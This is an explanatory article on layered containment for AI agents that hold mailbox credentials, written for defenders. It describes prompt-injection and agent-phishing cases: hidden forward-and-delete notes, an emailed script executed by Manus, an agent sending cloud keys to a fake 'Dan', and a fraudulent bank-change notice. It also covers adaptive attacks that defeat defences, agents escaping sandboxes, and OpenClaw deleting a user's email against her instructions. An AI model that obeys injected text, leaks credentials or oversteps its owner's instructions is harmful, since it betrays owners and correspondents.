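# Layered containment for AI agents that hold mailbox credentials

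## What a mailbox agent is and what its credentials give access to

A mailbox agent is a program that reads and answers email for a person or an office by running a language model in a loop and letting it call tools, such as ones that search the mailbox or send a message. The program needs a mailbox credential, which is anything that gives access to the mailbox, such as a password or a token from the mail provider. Strangers can send email to the mailbox, and a few of them may write messages intended to steer the model. Layered containment is the practice of designing the agent on the assumption that an attacker will sometimes control the model, and limiting the damage the attacker can do with that control.

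### One message, from arrival to reply

The running example is the accounts mailbox of an invented small company. It holds 40,000 messages, receives 150 a day, sends 30 replies a day and has 60 regular correspondents, mostly suppliers and customers. These numbers are also invented, for use in later estimates.

Suppose a supplier emails to ask whether the company has paid an invoice. The mail service, such as Gmail or Microsoft 365, stores the message. The agent's software checks the service for new mail every minute or so, finds the message and starts a session. A session is one run of the agent, with its context, memory, tools and any code it executes. The context is the text the model works on. When the session starts, it contains the owner's instructions and a description of each tool.

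The model can't access the mailbox directly. It only produces text, which can include tool calls, each made up of a tool's name and the values to use with it. Anthropic's *Gmail*, the listing for the connector between Gmail and the company's model Claude, names 24 tools. In the supplier's case, the model might first produce a call to `get_message` with the number of the new mail. The surrounding software attaches the credential and passes the request to the mail service, which checks that the credential is valid for the operation and returns the message. The software adds the message to the context and runs the model again. The model's next output is a call to `search_threads` with the invoice number, and the service returns the old correspondence, including a payment confirmation. On the third pass, the model produces a call to `reply` with two sentences of text, and the supplier receives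 them as an ordinary email from the accounts department.

The mail service made each decision on the credential alone, so it could not tell whether a request reflected the owner's wishes or a stranger's text. By the third pass, the owner's instructions, the supplier's email and a piece of the archive were all in one stretch of text. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) traces the underlying weakness to this mixing, because models receive everything as a single sequence of tokens (the word fragments they process) and cannot reliably weigh an instruction by where it came from.

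### Jailbreaks, injections and compromised sessions

A jailbreak is input that makes a model break the rules set by its training or instructions, and the attacker is usually the person typing. In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in content that the agent reads, such as an incoming email, and the model follows them. Willison coined the term "prompt injection" after SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. He wants jailbreaking and prompt injection kept distinct because developers who confuse them tend to dismiss injection as a matter of chatbots embarrassing their makers. His email example is a friendly note asking the assistant to forward the owner's password-reset messages and then delete them. The owner may never see such a note. Engadget's *Claude can help manage your email inbox* explains that an attacker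 can write it in white on white or at font size zero, and the model will still read it.

The distinction matters less for containment because both attacks end in a compromised session, defined for planning purposes as one in which an attacker chooses every output. This assumption is pessimistic, since many real injections gain only partial control or none. But nobody is good at predicting which malicious sentences would work on which model, and with this assumption the designer doesn't have to.

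The definition of a session has to include code as well as text, as a case in TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email* shows. Researchers at the security firm Salt Labs emailed a disguised script to a Gmail account connected to Manus, a commercial AI agent. The agent decoded the script, ran it on its own server, and warned the owner only afterwards. Salt Labs reported the flaw and says the attack no longer works. The test script was harmless, but an attacker in the same position would have had a running program as well as the mail tools.

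A mailbox agent can also cause losses without an attacker. Engadget reports that OpenClaw, an agent that people can give access to their own computers, deleted emails belonging to Summer Yue, a safety researcher at Meta, against her instructions. A limit on deletion would have helped her just as much as it would help someone whose agent had been hijacked.

### The kinds of mailbox credential

Credentials differ in how much they open and how long they last.

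| Credential | What it is | What it opens, and for how long |
|---|---|---|
| Password | The owner's own secret for the account | The whole account, settings included, until the owner changes it; a second login factor may still block a thief |
| App password | A generated password for a program that cannot handle a second factor | Usually all the mail, with no second factor, until the owner revokes it |
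| Access token | A short-lived key that the provider issues to a program | The operations the owner approved, often for about an hour |
| Refresh token | A long-lived key that obtains new access tokens | The same operations, often for months, until it expires or someone revokes it |
| Service account key | A private key for an account that belongs to a program, with no person behind it | In a company's mail system, possibly every employee's mailbox, if an administrator has allowed that |

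Tokens usually come from OAuth 2.0, a standard that lets the user approve a program on the provider's own site, so the program never sees the password. For example, Anthropic's *Claude for Gmail* (2025) describes the user going to Google to authorise access. A token can also carry permissions, called scopes, that are narrower than access to the whole mailbox.

Anyone with a copy of one of these credentials, in its ordinary form, can use it from any machine. Stealing a credential therefore does a different kind of harm from misusing a session. An attacker who controls the accounts agent for ten minutes can search and send mail during that time. If he also copies the refresh token, he can continue from his own computer after the company shuts the agent down, until someone revokes the token.

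### Why a mailbox is a dangerous thing to hand over

A mailbox is meant to accept messages from anyone, including strangers, whereas most other stores that an owner might connect to an agent, such as a calendar or a company file server, hold mainly what known people have put there. The accounts mailbox receives about 55,000 messages a year, and a sender needs no account, password or prior contact to put text in front of the model. Rishi Bhargava, interviewed in Tom's Guide's *3 accounts you should think twice about letting an AI agent access*, calls email one of the easiest ways to deliver an injection.

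The credentials also give access to the archive of old mail. Angus Reid Forum describes how people have come to treat email as a "virtual storage unit" for receipts, confirmations and shipping updates, more than as a place for conversation. An accounts department's archive also holds bank details, contracts, disputes and the occasional payslip sent to the wrong address. Nobody has sorted this material by sensitivity, because the mailbox wasn't planned as a store. The search tool that lets the agent find one invoice among 40,000 messages will find every message containing the word "password" just as quickly.

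Access to a mailbox also gives access to other accounts. Most online services email a reset link to users who have forgotten their password. Anyone who knows the address can request a link, and anyone who can read the mailbox can use it. Bhargava describes access to an inbox as practically "the keys to your digital life". He co-founded Descope, which sells identity security, so he has a commercial interest in the warning, but the mechanism is easy to check independently. Engadget makes the same point about the verification codes that services send at login. The credential therefore gives access to accounts that the owner never connected to the agent and may have forgotten. A second login factor on those accounts helps, provided that it does not also arrive by email.

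Finally, the agent can send mail as its owner. Its messages come from the genuine address, pass the checks that receiving servers use to catch forged senders, and can appear in a years-old thread, so sixty correspondents have good reason to believe them. If the agent writes from the accounts mailbox to say that the company has changed banks, some customers will pay into the new account. The same access can help hide the fraud. The tools in Anthropic's list include moving threads to the trash and creating filters, which keep sorting new mail after the session ends.

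### The lethal trifecta

Willison coined the term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally in a way that could leak data. If a system has all three, an attacker can plant an instruction in the content to make the model collect private data and send it out. Much of Willison's concern is that users will combine the three by accident when they mix tools from different makers through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting tools to models.

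A mailbox alone combines untrusted content (incoming mail), private data (the archive) and a channel for sending data out (outgoing mail). Willison's *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (2025) describes a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, since fixed by Microsoft, that let one incoming email set up a data theft. The data left inside a web address rather than in outgoing mail, so removing an agent's ability to send mail does not necessarily stop data from getting out.

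Willison advises users to avoid combining the three capabilities. The advice is sound, but an agent of this kind that followed it could do little of its job. Without the archive, the accounts agent cannot tell a supplier whether the company has paid. If it reads mail only from known senders, it misses new customers and can still receive malicious mail from a known sender's hijacked account. If it can write drafts but not send them, a person has to review 30 replies a day. That last arrangement is probably right for many offices. An owner who wants the agent to do more has to keep all three capabilities and limit each one.

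The trifecta also describes only the theft of data. An attacker can destroy the archive without an outward channel, and the message about the new bank account contains nothing private. A designer therefore needs a broader measure, exposure, which is the most that a compromised session can read, send, change or destroy before someone stops it.

### How common these agents are, and what they may do unasked

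*Need or Reputation* (2026), a study of how language models act as gatekeepers, cites a six-month field experiment across 66 firms in which office workers with a generative AI tool saved about two hours a week on email. It also lists Gemini in Gmail and OpenClaw as tools that people already use to draft and revise sensitive business mail. Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026) says agents spread to ordinary users at the beginning of 2026. Axios' cybersecurity reporter, who had been wary of agents, now lets them triage her email.

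Estimates of how many people use agents vary widely. *40% of Americans would let AI agents act for them* (Rijo, 2026) reports a survey of 7,675 people which found that 8% of US adults use agentic AI. The Paypers' *SEON survey on consumer trust in AI agents* reports that 68% of 2,026 US adults surveyed in October 2026 by SEON, a fraud-prevention company, use an agent at least weekly. The two surveys almost certainly use different definitions of "agent". Even the lower figure would be some 20 million Americans, though by no means all of them have connected a mailbox. TechRadar quotes a 2026 report by Menlo that 36% of consumers have given agents access to email, ahead of web browsers (33%) and calendars (27%). TechRadar gives no base for these percentages, so the ranking is more informative than the numbers.

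The products can also do more without asking than before. Claude's Gmail connector could not send mail until the change described in 9to5Google's *Claude can now send emails in Gmail, even without your approval*. According to Anthropic's *Use Google Workspace connectors*, Claude now sends, replies to and forwards mail, and by default it asks the user before each of these actions. In Auto mode, the actions can run without asking unless an automated check flags them or the user's organisation requires approval. Anthropic warns that the check can miss risky actions. Google Cloud also lists sending, replying and forwarding among the actions of its Gmail connector for Gemini Enterprise. Engadget notes that Claude can move mail to the trash but cannot delete it permanently. The connector's tool list has no tool for permanent deletion, so no wording in an email can make the connector do it.

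### Defence in depth and assume breach

That small limit reflects two older ideas, defence in depth and assuming breach. Defence in depth began as a military term for holding several lines, so that an attacker who breaks through one meets another. Computer security specialists borrowed the term, and around 2000 the US National Security Agency was promoting it as a strategy for protecting networks. Assuming breach means designing a system as if an attacker has already taken over some component. Microsoft made this a working rule for its cloud services in the 2010s, when many security teams had stopped believing they could keep every intruder out of a large network. In a mailbox agent, the component assumed to be compromised is the session, including the model. A layer is therefore a control that operates outside the model and still limits harm when other controls have failed, so a second paragraph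 of warnings in the prompt doesn't count as one.

### The naive build

Someone at the invented company builds the accounts agent in an afternoon. The script runs on a rented server and includes a tool for executing code, because suppliers send spreadsheets. The builder stores a token for the full mailbox in an environment variable, a named value that the operating system passes to a program when it starts. By default, the server can reach the whole internet. For safety, the builder writes a prompt telling the agent to keep financial information confidential, ignore any instructions inside emails, and never discuss changes of bank details. The agent answers its 30 messages a day, mostly well, and after a month nobody at the company thinks about it much.

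This agent has no layered containment. Code that runs in the session can normally read the token from the environment variable, and the open network lets that code send it anywhere. The agent's rules are text in the same context as the attacker's text, and they fail often enough under attack that a designer who assumes breach treats them as already broken. An attacker who gets one email past the rules can reach all 40,000 messages, all 60 correspondents and every outside account whose password can be reset through that address. The only remaining obstacles are the provider's sending limits and the chance that someone in the office notices.

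## Why instructions to the model cannot be the security boundary

The prompt in the naive build told the accounts agent never to discuss changes of bank details. The company could leave that rule in the prompt, perhaps in firmer language, and rely on the model to follow it. Or it could assume that the model will eventually break the rule, and put a small program between the model and the mail service that holds any outgoing message containing an account number until a person has read it. The program is cruder than the prompt. It will delay some harmless mail, and an attacker may find a way of writing an account number that it misses. But text in an incoming email can't switch the program off, because it doesn't follow instructions in emails.

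A security boundary is a point in a system where a mechanism blocks whatever the rules forbid, however the request is worded. A design that uses the prompt as its boundary depends on the model following its instructions.

### Instructions and data in one stream

A language model uses all the tokens in its context to compute a probability for each possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the context and repeats the calculation. The owner's rules and the supplier's email are both in that context. The software marks where each begins, and developers train models to give the owner's text more weight. But the markers are tokens in the same sequence, and nothing outside the calculation checks whether the email influenced the choice to call the `reply` tool. Training makes the model likely to follow the owner's rules on the kinds of input the developers thought of, but does not guarantee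 that it will on inputs nobody has tried.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argues that prompt injection may never be totally mitigated in the way that SQL injection can be. Developers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which send the command and the user's text to the database separately, so the database never interprets the text as a command. A language model can't keep them separate because it makes no distinction between instructions and data, and "there is only ever 'next token'". David C hasn't proved that full mitigation is impossible, but he advises organisations to plan as if it is. He would rather treat the model as a "confused deputy", a privileged program that someone with fewer privileges can trick into misusing its access. Developers can repair an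 ordinary confused deputy, but he considers language models "inherently confusable". Designers should therefore put most of their effort into safeguards that don't use a language model and that restrict what the system can do. If a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, he suggests, it may not be a good use for a language model.

### What stricter instructions changed

In *Phishing for Lobsters* (2026), the data security company Varonis tested how much stricter instructions help a mail agent. The researchers had an OpenClaw agent named Pinchy monitor a Gmail inbox filled with invented but realistic business mail, including cloud service keys and a customer list. They ran the agent on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, under two sets of instructions. According to it-daily's *Susceptible to phishing attacks*, the Generic profile had default instructions, and the Strict profile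 added explicit rules for detecting phishing and verifying identity.

In one scenario, someone emailed from an outside Gmail address, claiming to be the team lead, "Dan", and to need access to the company's staging servers during an emergency. Under both profiles, the agent searched the mailbox and sent that person cloud access keys, database passwords and server logins in plain text. The model's written reasoning afterwards correctly described this as a policy violation, so the rule was available to the model but did not prevent the action. In another scenario, someone casually asked for the week's customer export, saying he was working from home. The agent sent the details of 247 business customers, again under both profiles.

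The Strict profile did help against a fake gift card offer. Under the Generic profile, the agent opened the link and typed made-up login details into the form before it identified the page as phishing, while under the Strict profile it blocked the page immediately. A malicious application that asked for access through Google's real login process failed under both profiles.

Varonis doesn't give the number of runs per scenario, so the test shows that these failures happen but not how often. The emails were plain requests with no hidden instructions, so the attacker needed no technical skill. Varonis calls this "agent phishing" to distinguish it from injection. It describes its successful fixes as architectural, but the first one it recommends is treating the agent's instruction file as a security control. Varonis reports that extra safety text in that file reduced compromises but was not a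 complete defence in the credential tests.

In a larger study of how much the wording matters, *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface*, Litvak (2026) gave 11 models 2,000 synthetic emails under each of ten system prompts, the standing instructions that an owner gives a model. Half of the emails were phishing and contained real malicious links. In each of the 220,000 evaluations, the model decided whether to proceed with the email's link or block it. With GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old OpenAI model, the share of phishing emails that got through ranged from under 1% to 97%, depending only on the system prompt. The 97% came from an ordinary prompt describing an executive assistant whose main concern was to avoid delays. The most cautious prompt let through only 7% of phishing on average across the models, but it also blocked 57% of legitimate mail, which would be unacceptable to any accounts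 department.

Litvak then wrote more specific prompts. One told the model to check whether the sender's domain matched the link's domain. With it, GPT-4o-mini caught 93.7% of the phishing and wrongly blocked only 3.8% of the legitimate mail. However, an attacker can register a domain for about $10 a year and use it in both places. On 73 emails that did this, GPT-4o-mini with the same prompt caught 30.1%. The models had followed the instruction. Across all models, 281 mistaken approvals were long enough to contain reasoning, and Litvak counts 98% of them as relying on the matching domains. A further prompt that accounted for this trick raised GPT-4o-mini's detection to 76.7%, but it led Claude Haiku 4.5 to block 67.6% of legitimate mail.

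These rates are not reliable estimates for a current agent facing prompt injection. Litvak tested ordinary phishing, left out the large reasoning models, and used legitimate mail in which 98.4% of senders' domains matched their links, which made the domain rule look better. His more durable finding is that a model can follow a rule perfectly and still fail, because the attacker controls what the model has to check.

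### Instructions that go missing

A rule in the prompt can also drop out of the context, and then even a perfectly obedient model cannot follow it. When a session's text nears the limit of what the model can take in, the agent's software compacts it by having a model summarize the earlier turns, and the session continues from the summary. Summer Yue, the Meta researcher whose OpenClaw agent deleted her email, had told it to wait for her approval before acting. By her account, the size of her inbox triggered compaction, and her instruction was lost in the process.

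Compaction can also give a stranger's text the owner's authority. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (Fei, Fei and colleagues, 2026) studied this with Progent, a program that derives a list of permitted actions from the user's request and blocks everything else. Progent runs outside the agent's model, so it should keep working when the model fails. With a list fixed at the first request, the agent finished only 12% of later tasks. Deriving a new list for each request raised this to 68%. But in all 1,108 automatic compactions the researchers recorded in the coding agents Claude Code and Codex, the software inserted the summary of the earlier conversation as a user message. Progent then treated that model-written summary, which could include an attacker's text, as the user's own words.

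In one test of Progent, the user named an account for the rent, and a notice from the attacker then listed a different account, with no instruction to use it. The user then asked the agent to pay. When Progent's policy was based on the user's own words, it never allowed a payment to the attacker's account. When the policy was based on a frontier model's summary, it allowed the payment in 91% of cases with one policy-writing model and 59% with another.

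Fei and colleagues also prove a limit that applies to any checker that sees only text, with no separate record of who wrote it. Let p_L be the probability that the checker approves a payment to the account in a genuine record, and p_A the probability that it approves one to the account in a forged record. Then

p_L − p_A ≤ TV(P_L, P_A)

where P_L and P_A are the probability distributions of everything the checker reads in the two cases. TV, the total variation distance, measures how far they differ, from 0 when they are identical to 1 when they never overlap. Suppose that the distance between genuine and forged supplier invoices is 0.1. A checker that approves 95% of the genuine invoices must then approve at least 85% of the forged ones, and a careful forger can bring the distance close to zero. A more capable model cannot beat this limit, because the limit covers every possible way of reading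 the text. The checker needs information from outside the text, such as a reliable record of the sender. The researchers' own repair authenticates the user's messages when they arrive and passes them to Progent unchanged, while the agent continues to work from the summary. In 40 test episodes under attack, no action by the attacker succeeded.

### Attackers who adapt

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve of the many methods proposed for making models and prompts more resistant to attack, some against jailbreaks and some against prompt injections. Most had reported attack success rates near zero, but their developers had usually measured those rates with fixed lists of known attacks or with weak automated ones. Nasr and colleagues instead adapted the attacks to each defence. They used automated methods that proposed attacks, scored the results and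 used the scores to improve later attempts over many rounds. They also held an online competition with more than 500 participants. Attack success rates rose above 90% for most of the twelve defences.

Two of the defences relied only on the prompt. Spotlighting uses special markers to separate trusted from untrusted text, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's task after the untrusted text. Fixed attacks succeeded against them as little as 1% of the time, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. Training on examples of attacks did no better. Against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injection, the success rate rose from 2% with fixed attacks to 96% with adaptive ones.

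The researchers also tested four detectors, separate models that try to flag malicious text. Three let through more than 90% of the adaptive attacks, and the best, PIGuard, let through 71%. Many of the successful messages contained nothing obviously hostile. One presented deleting a file as company policy for rescheduling meetings. A detector strict enough to flag that message would also flag a lot of legitimate office mail.

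The attackers in these tests could use a lot of computing power, and the automated attack on the detectors received each detector's confidence score after every attempt. A stranger who emails the accounts agent sees at most a reply, but he may be able to set up the same product on his own mailbox and practise there. The human competitors also did well with limited feedback. Where the researchers compared the two, people collectively broke every scenario, while the automated search broke 69%.

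The models in that study are old by now, but later work points in a similar direction. According to Fei and colleagues, AutoDojo, another adaptive test, found that defences that restrict the agent's actions were the most robust. SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks* describes a test of 15 commercial models with single prompts and with longer conversations. The attack success rate rose from 2.7% for single prompts to 24.7% for conversations against GPT-5.4, and from 3.6% to 16.2% against Claude Opus 4.6. For three small Amazon models, the rate was lower in conversations. Cisco's testers talked to the models directly, but any stranger can also hold a conversation with an agent that answers email.

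### Injection rates in 2026

The newest models resist prompt injection far better than the ones that Nasr and colleagues attacked, although developers measure this in different ways. The security firm Gray Swan runs a benchmark with 1,130 distinct attacks across 28 scenarios in coding, tool use and graphical interfaces. The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) gives the results after one attempt and after 15. Anthropic also tests agents that use a web browser, with and without extra safeguards. For Opus 5, these safeguards, called Auto mode, scan what the model reads for injections and use a separate classifier to review risky actions.

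VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* explains that Anthropic measures both the share of attack attempts that succeed and the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeds. OpenAI instead published a robustness score for known attacks on connectors in its GPT-5.5 system card, where a higher score is better. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, reports OpenAI's more recent scores. Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* covers Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker, which compares models from many developers.

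| Model | Test | Result | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan benchmark | 0.2% success after 1 attempt, 2.0% after 15 | The Space Lab |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan benchmark | 20.0% success after 15 attempts | The Space Lab |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic's browser test | 3.7% success without safeguards; none in 129 scenarios with them | The Space Lab |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic's browser test | 31.5% of attempts without safeguards, 0.5% with them | VentureBeat |
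| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI's instruction hierarchy tests | 97.13% robust to indirect injection, 99.99% to direct | Cross |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Frontier Hazard Tracker | 2.3% success | Fakti |
| Nvidia Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | Frontier Hazard Tracker | 94.3% success | Fakti |

Rows from different tests can't be ranked against each other, because the attacks, the number of attempts and the unit of counting all differ. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, reports that the model did as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test in the card. The Opus 5 rows are therefore a reasonable guide to Opus 5.5. Without production safeguards, however, Opus 5.5 refused openly malicious requests less often than any other model Anthropic compared. A new version can get better at one kind of resistance and worse at another. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the newsletter writer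 thezvi quotes OpenAI as saying it adjusted both of those models "after observing regressions in jailbreak resistance".

Even if the 129 scenarios were a random sample of the situations an agent meets, the zero in the table would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.3%, at 95% confidence. They are not a random sample, and a real attacker would look for the situations that Anthropic left out. *FrontierBreach*, the security company PromptArmor's own benchmark, claims successful attacks on frontier models from every provider.

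### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Sending an email costs almost nothing, so an attacker can try many times. Suppose that each hostile message has the same probability p of hijacking the agent. One message fails with probability 1 − p, and n messages all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n

With a success rate of 0.1% and 1,000 messages, this gives 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%.

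| Success rate per message | 10 messages | 100 messages | 1,000 messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

If one in a thousand of the accounts mailbox's 55,000 messages a year were hostile, the agent would face 55 attacks a year. At the 0.2% attack success rate measured for Opus 5, the chance of at least one hijacking in a year would be about 10%. An attacker who sent 1,000 messages over the year, roughly three a day, would have about an 86% chance of succeeding at least once.

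The formula assumes that the attempts are independent, and published results for repeated attempts don't fit that assumption very well. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives success rates for that older model of 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63% after a hundred. Starting from 4.7%, the formula predicts 38% after ten and 99% after a hundred. VentureBeat reports a similar gap for Claude Opus 4.6 in a graphical interface without safeguards, where the rate rose from 17.8% for one attempt to 78.6% by the 200th, compared with a predicted rate of practically 100%.

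The likely reason is that the average hides large differences between scenarios. Attacks succeed quickly in some and hardly ever in others, so repeated attempts on a resistant one are mostly wasted. This gives limited reassurance to an owner who runs one particular agent and doesn't know which kind it is. The formula can also underestimate the attacker's success, because an attacker who learns from failed attempts raises p over time. Once a message works, the attacker can send it to every similar agent.

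To keep the chance of a hijacking across 1,000 independent attempts below 1%, the success rate per attempt, p, would have to be about 0.001%, or one in 100,000. To demonstrate that rate, a developer would need around 300,000 attempts without a success, and the result would hold only for attacks like those in the test.

### What better models are worth

Models are nonetheless quickly becoming more resistant. On Anthropic's browser test, the attack success rate without safeguards fell from 31.5% for Opus 4.8, released in May 2026, to 3.7% for Opus 5 in July. That is a large improvement, though The Decoder's headline, *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, goes further than the evidence. Developers have also responded to the criticism that fixed attacks prove little. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a model that the company trained through self-play to attack its other models,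 so that OpenAI can find and fix weaknesses before release. *The Attacker Moves Second* showed that a dozen mostly academic defences failed against adaptive attackers, but that doesn't mean every future model will fail as badly.

Fixed rules also miss things that only a reader can notice. In the Varonis test with the malicious application, the request led to a genuine Google login page, which a simple list of approved sites would have let through. The agent checked where Google would send the user afterwards, judged that site suspicious and stopped. In the accounts mailbox, a reply that gives a regular customer the wrong total would pass any check on the recipient's address, but a model that has read the earlier correspondence might catch the error.

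Reducing the number of compromises also helps. With n hostile messages a year and a success rate of p, the expected number of compromises is n × p. If each causes a loss of at most L, the expected loss is at most n × p × L. Cutting p to a tenth lowers this limit as much as cutting L to a tenth, and owners should do both if they can.

But the owner knows much less about p, which depends on the attacker's effort, the current version of the model and messages that nobody has written yet. L depends largely on permissions, which the owner can set and check. If the accounts agent receives 55 hostile messages a year and each has a 0.2% chance of succeeding, the expected number of compromises is 0.11 a year, or about one every nine years. The company could probably tolerate that rate if a compromise exposed a few dozen messages, but not if it exposed the whole archive and every account with a password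 reset link.

Model training, prompts and detectors therefore still help make compromises rarer. The range from 2.3% to 94.3% in Gray Swan's tracker suggests that the choice of model matters a great deal. A good prompt tells the agent what its job is and prevents some mistakes and crude attacks, as the Strict profile did with the gift card. But more instructions aren't always better. Under one of Litvak's narrow prompts, Claude Haiku 4.5 caught 75.4% of the phishing, compared with an average of 94.6% under the six general ones. An owner should test a prompt on the model that will use it, and again when the model changes.

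Detectors can stop many attacks with little overhead. In tests of a browser agent on Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic found that its improved safeguards cut the attack success rate from 8.0% to 1.4%. Nasr and colleagues, who broke every detector they tried, still consider them useful against unsophisticated attacks. But a detector is also a model that reads the attacker's text, so the company shouldn't rely on one to catch misuse when deciding which permissions to give the agent. David C suggests assuming, for each tool, that an injection could do as much harm as an attacker with direct access to the tool.

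## Writing down what a compromised session can do

The first step in following David C's advice is to write a threat model, a document that lists what the attacker controls, what must stay out of his reach, what he might want, and what the design doesn't try to prevent. For the accounts mailbox, it might be two or three pages long. Someone who knows the office should help write it, because a programmer may not know that the tax authority's login codes arrive in that mailbox.

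### What the attacker controls

In a compromised session, the attacker chooses which tools the model calls and every value in each call, including the recipients and search terms. The attacker also controls what the agent reports about itself, such as its summary of the day's work or its reason for requesting approval.

If the session can run code, the attacker can also run programs on that machine. A cautious designer assumes that the attacker has taken over the kernel too, the core of the operating system, which controls what every other program may do. *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi et al., 2026), a design for confining agents, makes this assumption because agents have already used misconfigurations and software bugs to escape from the environments meant to contain them. An accounts agent with no tool for running code is harder to take over this way, but a flaw in the program that opens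 attachments might be enough.

The attacker also controls anything that the session can write and a later session will read. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) describes an attack, MINJA, that planted entries in agents' memory through queries alone, with a success rate of 98.2%. The survey covers papers up to April 2026, and none of the benchmarks in it tests attacks that carry over between sessions. A low injection rate on one of these benchmarks is therefore little evidence that an agent's memory is safe.

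Other agents can also pass on an attack. *Agentic AI Security* (Chhabra, Datta and colleagues, 2025) cites tests in which 94.4% of agents were vulnerable to prompt injection and all were vulnerable to attacks that exploit trust between agents. If the company later adds a payments agent that reads the accounts agent's notes, the designer should treat those notes as if the attacker had written them.

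### What has to stay trusted

The design depends on some parts to keep working when the session is compromised. These parts are called trusted, and it is better to have fewer of them. The most important is the broker, a separate program that holds the mailbox credential and carries out only the session requests that its rules permit. The others are the rules themselves, the mail service, the logs, and the phone or computer on which a person approves requests.

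An office runs so much of its business through the mailbox that it can easily put one of these parts within the attacker's reach. If approval requests arrive there as links, code in the session may be able to open them and approve the attacker's own requests. If security alerts go there, the session may be able to delete them. If the company rents the broker's server under that email address, the attacker can request a password reset for the hosting account, read the link through the session, and take over the broker. The broker should also show the message's actual recipient and text on the approver's phone, because the attacker would control any summary from the session.

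The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which five other government agencies helped write, recommends isolating agents where they can't write to logs. In one of its examples, an insider asks an agent that installs software patches to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow it.

### Comparing Airlock and Tracekit Box

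Airlock and Tracekit Box both have explicit threat models. Tracekit Box is an open-source system that runs each agent job in its own virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own kernel). In *Tracekit Box*, Ghosh (2026) assumes that the agent is hostile from the start. The two models differ mainly in their assumptions about the host, the physical machine and operating system that run the virtual machines.

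| | Airlock | Tracekit Box |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker controls | The agent, its tools, the kernel under them, and possibly the host | Everything inside the agent's virtual machine |
| Must stay trusted | The processor, its firmware, and a second virtual machine that enforces the policy and holds the credentials | The host and its operator, the program that decides and signs each request, and the person who approves connections |
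| Outside the guarantees | Physical attacks, denial of service, wrong answers from the agent, misuse of authorised remote services | What the agent sends to a permitted site, and what its programs do inside the virtual machine |

Airlock's assumption is safer, because an agent that escapes to the host may take over whatever else runs there. But Airlock depends on processor features that no commercial chip offered when Abdollahi and colleagues wrote, so they tested it on an emulator and a development board. Tracekit Box runs on ordinary hardware, but an agent that escaped to the host would be on the machine that holds the keys. The company could get some of Airlock's protection without special hardware by running the broker on a different machine from the session.

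The exclusions matter more for a mailbox agent. The agent has to reach the mail service, which is an authorised remote service. In either system, an email falsely telling customers that the company has changed banks would go through a permitted connection. Airlock can check a web request's method, which might distinguish reading mail from sending it, but not an honest reply from a fraudulent one. Even if either system kept the credential out of the session, the attacker could still misuse the mailbox through the agent's normal tools. The accounts agent therefore needs rules about mail as well as a strong sandbox.

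Abdollahi and colleagues also write down what should still hold if a trusted part fails. If the agent gets around the network controls, it should still have no credentials. If an attacker takes over the machine that enforces the policy, earlier log entries should remain intact. A mailbox threat model can likewise list what should still hold if each of its own controls fails.

### The reference monitor

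The requirements for a broker go back to the reference monitor, which James Anderson described in a 1972 planning study for the US Air Force. Whenever a program tries to use data, the monitor checks the attempt against a set of rules. Anderson required that programs be unable to bypass or tamper with the monitor, and that it be small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

If the accounts broker checks the recipient only when the agent calls `reply`, a compromised session might still get mail out by creating a filter that forwards incoming messages. A person might also approve a draft to a regular customer, and the session might then edit the draft and send it, so the broker has to check the final message at the moment of sending. Australian Signals Directorate guidance warns about a related mistake, in which a system checks permissions once at startup and an attacker later exploits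 the outdated approval.

Tampering is simpler. If code in the session can edit the file containing the broker's rules, the attacker can add himself to the list of permitted recipients.

The size requirement is the hardest to meet. The part of Airlock that decides on each file request adds only 552 lines of code, but it runs on a full operating system kernel that also has to be trustworthy. Tracekit Box has about 25,600 lines. Ghosh tested parts of it with many malformed inputs, which produced nine findings, all since fixed. The company can keep its broker small by offering the session five or six operations instead of all 24 tools in a connector like Anthropic's. A language model acting as the checker would fail this requirement, because nobody can yet analyse one well enough to know everything it would approve.

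### Least privilege

Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out the principle of least privilege in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), which holds that every program and user should work with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. They recommended it mainly to limit the damage from accidents and errors, so it also applies to an agent that misunderstands its owner. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, argues similarly that the software around a model determines how much harm the model can do.

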